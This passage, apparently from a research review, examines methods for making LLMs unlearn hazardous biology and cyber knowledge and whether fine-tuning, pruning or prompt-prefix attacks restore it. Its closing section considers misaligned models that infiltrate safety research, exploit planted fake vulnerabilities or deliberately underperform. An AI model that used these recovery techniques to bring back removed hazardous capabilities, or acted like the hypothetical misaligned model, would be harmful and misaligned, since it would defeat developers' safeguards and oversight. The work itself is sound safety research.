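| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 28.0 → 50.5 | 27.3 → 55.8 | 20.2 → 37.2 |
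| WMDP biology | 64.0 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 27.9 → 47.6 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 22.1 → 29.7 |
| Years | 68.4 | 33.0 → 64.3 | 30.7 → 37.4 | 27.0 → 51.5 | 32.7 → 39.4 |

This is good evidence that CIR works. Adding it to MLP Breaking cut accuracy after relearning by 29 points on biology and 19 on cybersecurity, while MMLU accuracy stayed within half a point of the original. But relearning still recovered about an eighth of the original biology knowledge and more than a third of the cybersecurity knowledge, counting only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. CIR also did little to improve RMU on the two WMDP subjects, so the choice of loss matters a lot.

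Xiao and colleagues also looked at which directions relearning restores. Plain gradient ascent mostly changed the leading principal components of the model's activations, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change in minor components. They derive a simplified formula for the share recovered,

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

where σ² is the variance along a direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If an attack recovers 90% along one direction, the formula predicts about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. A longer attack should recover more, although they argue separately that gradients along minor directions tend to cancel out.

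Their own method, which removes the leading components from the loss as well, reduced cybersecurity accuracy after relearning from 37.2% to 31.6% when added to CIR. Removing the same number of random directions instead left accuracy at 37.6%. On biology the gap was only about three points, which is probably about one question. No outside group appears to have published a comparable test of MUDMAN or RepSelect.

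### How RepSelect works

RepSelect simplifies CIR and damps components instead of removing them completely. It first trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of temporary extra weights, for one pass over the forget set, so that the model shows the unwanted behaviour. Otherwise, a model that normally refuses might not activate the harmful representations, and unlearning would target harmless ones. This step serves the same purpose as MUDMAN's adversary, but RepSelect needs it only once.

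With the adapter active, the developer runs through the forget set again and adds up the gradient-ascent updates without applying them, then discards the adapter. Singular value decomposition splits each module's accumulated matrix into pairs of directions, one for incoming activations and one for arriving gradients. Each pair has a singular value that measures how strongly it contributes.

RepSelect then damps the 512 strongest directions. It divides an activation's component along each direction by the ratio of that direction's singular value to the smallest of the 512. For example, if there were only three directions, with singular values 10, 2 and 1, RepSelect would divide components of 5, 3 and 2 by 10, 2 and 1, leaving 0.5, 1.5 and 2.

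The same damping applies on the gradient side. Because the directions come from the accumulated update, both rounds act on the same numbers. The update's strengths of 10, 2 and 1 become 1, 1 and 1 after the first round, and 0.1, 0.5 and 1 after the second, so the direction that was strongest in the raw update ends up the weakest.

Finally, the developer applies the result in one step, scaled to keep disruption within a chosen limit. Sondej and colleagues settled on a single step after finding that longer runs caused more forgetting before an attack, but that the forgetting withstood the attack less well.

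The paper's revision recommends a variant that finds the directions on the retain set and divides by the squares of the singular values. With squared values, Qwen3.5-9B's probability of answering with facts about famous people after an attack was 23.8% using directions from the retain set and 37.5% using directions from the forget set. The main experiments still use the version described above, which needs no retain set.

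### Are the damped directions the shared ones?

To support their diagnosis, Sondej and colleagues measured how much of each update lay along the 50 leading principal components of the activations on forget text, in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The share of the analysed update, by squared length, was 33–41% for the baselines, 34% for a simulated fine-tuning attacker and about 6% for RepSelect. The overlap between baselines and attacker fits the explanation, but RepSelect's low figure follows from its design, and two-thirds of the attacker's update lay outside the top 50 components.

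The claim that the leading directions are shared and the minor ones are specific to the forget set is less well supported. The ten leading directions carry 19.3% of the variance on forget text and 4.5% on retain text, a ratio of 4.3. For directions 300 to 400, the ratio is 1.4. So relative to harmless text, the leading directions are more characteristic of the forget set than the minor ones are. The examples are also mixed. On Llama, a minor direction responds most to details such as the engineering of one rotavirus strain, but on another model the equivalent direction responds most to a sentence classifying the whooping cough pathogen as a bacterium.

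Damping the leading directions can still make sense, because retain text varies most along them, so a large step there does a lot of harm even if it also does a lot of forgetting. Raw gradient ascent takes its largest steps in those directions. The revised paper includes a derivation along these lines, in which the best update for a given amount of harm divides each direction by its variance on retain text. This argument requires large steps along the leading directions to be harmful, but it doesn't require the minor directions to be specific to dangerous knowledge.

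A more direct experiment supports the method whichever interpretation is right. Sondej and colleagues restricted the update to one band of directions at a time. Updates in the lower-variance bands generally caused more forgetting, and the attack reversed less of it. On Qwen with animal-abuse text, updates in the higher-variance bands caused more forgetting at first, but the attack reversed more of it.

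### RepSelect's results in absolute terms

The revised experiments cover three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite) and five datasets. Three datasets concern knowledge (WMDP biology, WMDP cybersecurity and facts about ten famous people), and two concern tendencies (sycophancy and answering questions about animal abuse). All methods had the same number of tuning trials and the same disruption limit, equivalent to a rise of about 0.4% in the loss on ordinary text. To attack each model, the team fine-tuned it for ten passes on similar data that excluded the test items, and recorded the point at which the attack was most successful.

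The main measure is answer probability, the average probability the model gives to each token of the right (or harmful) answer. In the ICML abstract, Sondej and colleagues reported a reduction 4 to 50 times larger than the best baseline's, and the revised range is 4 to 40. These multiples have the same problem as CIR's. The next table gives answer probability in percent for a set of runs on Llama with the biology questions. NPO, the best baseline here, is a relative of DPO that treats forget text as a dispreferred response.

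| Attack | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning on similar facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Fine-tuning on biology web text | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |

After fine-tuning on similar facts, RepSelect is 13 points below the original model and NPO is 2 points below, so RepSelect's reduction is 6.5 times as large. That ratio would be 8.7 if NPO's reduction were half a point smaller, so the absolute result is more informative. It is also quite strong, since RepSelect removed over three-quarters of the answer probability and the attack restored little of it. The main comparison, which averages the ten best trials, is similar, with 0.017 before the attack and 0.033 after it.

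The results were less dramatic when the attacked models answered the questions in their own words. They produced 16.9% of the words in the reference answer after RepSelect, 25.2% after NPO and 28.3% without unlearning. Some of these words will be ordinary ones, so it is unclear how much knowledge the 16.9% represents.

RepSelect was much less effective against tendencies. On Llama, the probability of abusive responses about animals was 0.128 after unlearning and 0.178 after the attack. The latter is only about 13% below the original model's probability under the same attack, and above the original model's 0.156 before any attack. Sondej and colleagues point out that small reductions per token compound. A 13% reduction per token makes any particular 50-token response about a thousand times less likely. But the model can phrase an abusive answer in many other ways, so abusive answers overall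 don't necessarily become a thousand times less frequent.

Sondej and Yang had anticipated the difficulty in the CIR paper. A dangerous fact is rare, so patterns common across texts are probably irrelevant to it. But deceptiveness or a desire for power may appear in many texts, so damping common patterns could protect the trait the developer wants to remove.

### Few-shot prompts and attackers who know the method

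An attacker without access to the weights can put a few solved examples in the prompt. With five examples, the original Llama scored 51.7% on the biology questions and NPO scored 51.1%, while a version of RepSelect tuned against this attack scored 0.1%. A model that had lost the facts but could still answer multiple-choice questions would get about 25% by guessing. A score near zero suggests that the model avoids the right option or no longer answers in the expected form. The result therefore shows that the prompt failed to elicit answers, but it is little evidence about whether the facts are gone. On animal abuse, RepSelect was only slightly better than the best baseline, Gradient Difference, with a harmful-response probability of 0.013 compared with 0.020.

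Sondej and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker estimates RepSelect's directions from separate data and applies the same damping while fine-tuning. On Llama this raised the biology answer probability only from 0.017 to 0.023, but the attack was weaker than ordinary fine-tuning in every case, so RepSelect's resistance to it adds little assurance. For animal abuse on Qwen, RMU resisted this attack better than RepSelect, ending at 0.048 compared with 0.102. A second adaptive attack, which trained only in the directions outside the 512 strongest, reached 2.7% on the biology questions, also less than ordinary fine-tuning.

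The five main baselines don't include TAR, MUDMAN or CIR, so those comparisons don't show how much RepSelect improves on methods built to resist relearning. The team did compare it with one such method, a version of NPO that nudges the weights towards relearning before each update. This version scored 15.6% after the attack, slightly worse than plain NPO.

RepSelect changes only MLP modules. The biology experiments targeted 189 questions, and Sondej and colleagues leave larger forget sets to future work. Sondej and Yang estimate that full biological and cyber safety would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts. Existing forget sets consist mostly of harmless text, so experts would have to write better ones, and publishing a precise collection of dangerous facts would be a security risk.

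## 2025 and 2026: what relearning tests prove and what a safety case needs

Sondej criticizes existing unlearning methods because fine-tuning brings the knowledge back. That criticism would lose much of its support if the fine-tuning were simply teaching the model the answers again. His evidence for RepSelect is that fine-tuning fails to restore the knowledge, which would mean little if the knowledge were still there and the attack had failed to recover it.

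### Does fine-tuning re-teach the answers?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that some tests teach the model new information, which testers can then mistake for old knowledge. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and the UK AI Security Institute, wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the 200 invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed and so unable to know the answers, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy rose significantly on held-out questions, which were supposed to be about different people. If the same rise appeared in an unlearned model, a tester could wrongly conclude that the unlearning had failed. The result depends on keeping all ten questions about each author on the same side of the split, which Feng and colleagues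 imply but don't state.

Deeb and Roger's RTT test separates the training facts (T) from the test facts (V) to prevent this kind of leakage. But the TOFU questions were also meant to be independent, so splitting the facts isn't enough by itself. The tester also needs to know how much training on T helps a model that never knew V. Deeb and Roger measured this for their invented birthdays, and such a model reached 31.2% accuracy. If their other datasets leaked as much, and the original model scored 60%, a model that had lost all knowledge of V would reach 52% of the original's accuracy. The unlearned models reached at least 88%, so re-teaching might explain some of the recovery but probably not most of it.

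Two other experiments avoid the problem because they use only material that doesn't contain the answers. The LessWrong post *Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models* (2026) tests six publicly available unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B by fine-tuning them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions. The table shows the accuracy of four of the six unlearned versions, in percent, before and after the maths training.

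| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| Gradient Difference | 26.4 → 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 → 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 |

A model cannot learn virology from school maths, so the RMU model must have kept most of the knowledge. The other results are less clear. The NPO model writes incoherent text whatever the prompt, so its higher score is hard to interpret. Gradient Difference had reduced general accuracy to the level of guessing, and the maths training apparently repaired the whole model, as we would expect if Sondej is right that fine-tuning repairs shared representations. IDK-AP regained only about a seventh of its lost accuracy, but its general accuracy was also poor, so this is not clearly a success.

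*Reversing Unlearning with Compression Techniques* describes recovering forgotten answers without training. It uses magnitude pruning, which compresses a model by setting its smallest weights to zero. Gradient Difference had lowered the probability of the forgotten answers to 0.028, and pruning 20% of the weights raised it to 0.979. For RMU, pruning raised it from 0.067 to 0.963. Pruning doesn't expose the model to any new text, so the answers were very likely still in the weights, which is strong evidence for Sondej's view of these two methods.

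Feng and colleagues extend their objection to prompts. Łucki and colleagues had used an automated search to find a 100-token prefix that raised an RMU model's accuracy on the biology questions to nearly 55%. A prefix of that length, drawn from a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, can hold about 1,500 bits. Feng and colleagues estimate that the right answers to 55% of the questions take up about 1,430 bits, which would fit in the prefix. But the search used fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how it could have put the answers to more than a thousand others into the prefix.

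Their supporting experiment is ambiguous as well. They trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorized them, then searched for a prefix on that model using seven questions. When they gave the prefix to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have carried information over from the trained model, or helped a weak model use information it already contained.

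### Choosing the right letter and explaining the answer

A tester can score a multiple-choice question by checking which letter the model assigns the highest probability, or by comparing the probabilities of the four answer texts. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning brought unlearned models back to about their original accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by answer text, particularly for NPO. The prompt attack on RMU shows a similar gap, with 53.9% accuracy by letter and 26.3% when the model had to write out its answer.

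*Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models* also looks at what the models write. Its author raised the scores of two RMU-type models by removing a direction from their activations, then read a sample of the answers that had changed. The reasoning supported the correct answer in only 40% of cases for one model and 47% for the other. But the figures were only 63% and 60% for questions the same models had answered correctly all along, so much of the bad reasoning comes from damage that the unlearning did to the models.

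A model that consistently chooses the right letter must have some information about the answer, so by Deeb and Roger's definition the knowledge has survived even if the model can't explain it. A developer worried about misuse will care more about whether the model can explain the answer, because an attacker doesn't need answers to multiple-choice questions. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend testing in every format that users might use. They also recommend limiting and disclosing how much information a test could add to the model.

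### Knowledge that a test can miss

Feng and colleagues found that relearning takes fewer examples when the fine-tuning data has the same format as the unlearning data. A tester who doesn't know how the developer unlearned the model may therefore underestimate how much of the capability remains.

In the comments on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger (2024) gives a more extreme example. Suppose a model uses its hazardous knowledge only when the prompt contains a secret password, and also resists fine-tuning. RTT would fail to recover the knowledge even though it was still in the weights. Roger didn't think this was a practical problem in 2024, because every existing method for resisting fine-tuning, including TAR, failed against some variant of the attack. He thinks good resistance is hopeless against an attacker with full access and decent resources,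 and that this is what makes RTT possible as a test of removal.

RTT therefore becomes less informative about removal as methods get better at resisting fine-tuning. RepSelect, for example, is designed to avoid the directions that fine-tuning changes most. Its edits could survive an attack because they destroyed the knowledge, or because they blocked it along directions that fine-tuning rarely changes. Sondej and colleagues' tests are thus good evidence of resistance but much weaker evidence of removal. The researchers also tuned every method to minimize the score after the same attack used in the tests, so the methods may resist other attacks somewhat less well than the results suggest.

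*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) suggests another way to resist relearning while the knowledge stays in the weights. It hypothesizes that current unlearning adds an inhibitor that blocks the knowledge in certain contexts, and that T and V share this inhibitor, so fine-tuning on T removes it and V comes back too. If so, adding several separate inhibitors should make the knowledge harder to recover.

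A commenter under Roger's post had the opposite worry, that RTT is too strict. If a developer removed everything about Harry Potter from a model, this might leave a Harry Potter-shaped hole, and a little fine-tuning could let the model recover the rest. Roger replied that an attacker or a misaligned model might be able to exploit such a hole. For example, if the developer had replaced every fact with its opposite, anyone who noticed could reverse the answers.

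### Models that never learned the material

The best control is a model trained the same way but without the forget data. Any improvement in this model under attack must be new learning, so the tester can see how much more the unlearned model improves under the same attack.

Such controls take little compute for small image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 50,000 labelled images in ten classes, then tried to make it forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on these pictures to around 50%, about the same as a control network trained from scratch without them. After fine-tuning on the retain set alone, accuracy on the forgotten pictures returned to nearly 100% for some of the unlearned networks but stayed at about 50% for the control. When the team added some of the forgotten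 pictures to the fine-tuning data, the control improved slightly on the others. This improvement is a direct measure of re-teaching.

The team had to use unusual pictures because the control classified typical ones correctly without having seen them. Tests of language models have the same problem with facts that can be guessed. The experiment is also much simpler than unlearning hazardous biology, where nobody can list every training text that contributed to the knowledge.

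Siddiqui and colleagues found that methods generally resisted relearning better when they moved the weights further from their original values. Adding random noise to every weight and then retraining on the retain set worked well, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images. RepSelect limits disruption, but it could still be compatible with the finding about weight distance, because large changes along minor directions may have little effect on ordinary text.

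Lee and colleagues used the same kind of control for language models. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a control, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialized model that had imitated the oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Two models can therefore behave almost identically and still differ in what they know.

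Lee and colleagues ran a parallel experiment in which the models had to forget multiplication and division. One of the team noted in a reply under their LessWrong post that even the oracle, which served as the control, reached 50% under the strongest attack. Without that control, a tester might have taken the same result from another model as proof that it was hiding an ability to multiply.

### The cost of distillation

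Imitation of this kind is called distillation, and Lee and colleagues propose it as a remedy. The developer first suppresses the knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a fresh model to imitate the suppressed one. The new model copies the behaviour without inheriting the old weights. To save compute, the developer can start from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

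Here α sets how much of the old model to destroy and β scales the noise. A larger α gives more resistance to relearning but needs more retraining. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute.

Roger called the intermediate settings "brutally expensive", because reaching half the resistance of filtering took about 30% of the compute. The method was also less impressive on WMDP. It made relearning harder for a 2-billion-parameter model but lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they retrained too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

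Sondej and colleagues accept that distillation works but say that it takes about as much compute as pretraining and so addresses a different setting. A RepSelect run takes 5 to 20 minutes. They present their results as concrete evidence that unlearning can be made robust after training, which Lee and colleagues had questioned. Bruce Lee, the first author of the distillation paper, went further in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), where he suspects that no method using little compute will ever be robust, because a network doesn't store a capability separately from the structure that supports everything else.

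The experiments don't settle this disagreement. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned directly on forget data, using 8 million tokens of Korean and nine learning rates. The attack on RepSelect's biology unlearning was weaker, using 282 short texts about other facts, so RepSelect may withstand it and still fail against an attack like Lee's. Sondej and colleagues also compared RepSelect with other unlearning methods and with the original model, but not with a model that had never learned the hazardous biology.

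### What a safety case could claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bruce Lee argues that robustly removing capabilities would let developers base safety cases on a model's inability to cause harm. He adds that suppressing capabilities may be enough for less severe threats.

To claim that a model cannot help with X, a developer must either have removed the relevant knowledge or have shown that the model resists every attack that is realistic in the setting. Suppression can be enough for the claim that the model will not help with X, if other safeguards are likely to catch the failures. For the "cannot" claim, the developer must also show that X depends on the missing knowledge and that an attacker can't easily supply it. As Roger points out, a model can relearn removed information from its prompt or work it out again.

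Sondej has distinguished between attackers who can change a model's weights and those who can only send it text. He and his co-authors say suppression is inadequate for open-weight models and fine-tuning services. They don't develop this into a safety case, so the applications to each setting below are inferences from the experiments, not Sondej's own position.

If users can only prompt the model, its developer can monitor conversations, block accounts and correct the model later. Suppression can therefore be a reasonable part of an argument that the model will not help with harmful tasks. The developer must still test the version that users get, since pruning it to save money could restore the suppressed knowledge. Roger notes that monitoring is also limited, because a company can rarely tell a student from a professional hacker.

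A claim of inability would need strong evidence from prompt attacks. Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect with solved examples in the prompt but not with jailbreaks, reasoning that jailbreaks target refusal training. That reasoning is doubtful, because the prefix search by Łucki and colleagues worked against RMU, which doesn't train refusal either. RepSelect's resistance to fine-tuning is still encouraging, because earlier work by Che and colleagues, which Feng and colleagues cite, suggests that fine-tuning attacks tend to recover at least as much as prompts do.

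A company that runs a **fine-tuning service** trains the model on data its customers upload. Screening the uploads for hazardous text is not enough, since training on harmless maths problems restored most of the RMU model's biology score. But the company controls the training method, the learning rate and the amount of data. It can test the model against the whole range it allows, unlearn again after the customer's training, or refuse to serve a model that fails a check. Demonstrated resistance seems most achievable in this setting, where RepSelect's results are also the most relevant. The tests would need to cover much more data than 282 short texts, as well as far more hazardous facts.

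An attacker with open or stolen weights can try any method for as long as they like, without monitoring. Sondej and colleagues point out that a release is irreversible, so the developer can't repair a shallow edit afterwards. A list of failed attacks is weak support for an inability claim here, because one new technique could recover the knowledge. The developer needs evidence of removal, ideally a comparison showing that the knowledge is as hard to train back into the model as it is to train into one that never had it.

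Even a model that never had the knowledge can learn it, as the arithmetic oracle learned multiplication. At most, removal can force the attacker to find the material and pay for the training. Whether this is enough depends on how scarce the material is.

Filtering the pretraining data is the most direct way to keep a model from learning unwanted knowledge. Roger lists it among his hopes for successful removal, but warns that a large model might infer the missing facts from the remaining data, and that a stricter filter could weaken its knowledge of related subjects. Tests on small models would not fully predict the outcome, so the developer would have to get an expensive training run right on the first attempt. Lee and colleagues consider precise filtering impractical at the required scale. They also argue that unlearning has the advantage that developers can see a harmful behaviour before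 suppressing it, whereas with filtering they have to predict which texts will combine to produce it.

### Limiting a misaligned model

Roger argues that removal would help against misalignment as well as misuse, because a misaligned model would be less dangerous without knowledge it needs to act against its developers. He would remove virology, most facts about the company that runs the model, known software vulnerabilities and descriptions of how an AI might take over. Models used for security or alignment work would keep the knowledge that work requires.

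One of his examples involves teaching a model false information. If 90% of the vulnerabilities it knows about are fake, and it can't tell which, trying to exploit one will probably expose the model. The chance of picking three real ones in a row would be about one in a thousand. Bruce Lee gives the example of a model that secretly wants to infiltrate safety research but doesn't know where the researchers hold their discussions. It might work out the location, but monitors could notice if it did so in written reasoning.

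Sondej mainly wants to remove bad tendencies, whereas Roger would leave any bad intention in place and take away some of the means to act on it. Roger's approach is easier to test, because a developer can measure whether a model knows a list of vulnerabilities. He expects RTT to be fairly robust even if the model deliberately underperforms, since the fine-tuning trains it to answer questions of the same kind.

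Roger doesn't think removal would work against a radically superintelligent system, which could rediscover whatever its developers had removed. He expects models to work out more for themselves as they improve. Removal would therefore be most useful while models are already dangerous but still depend on what they have learned from people.
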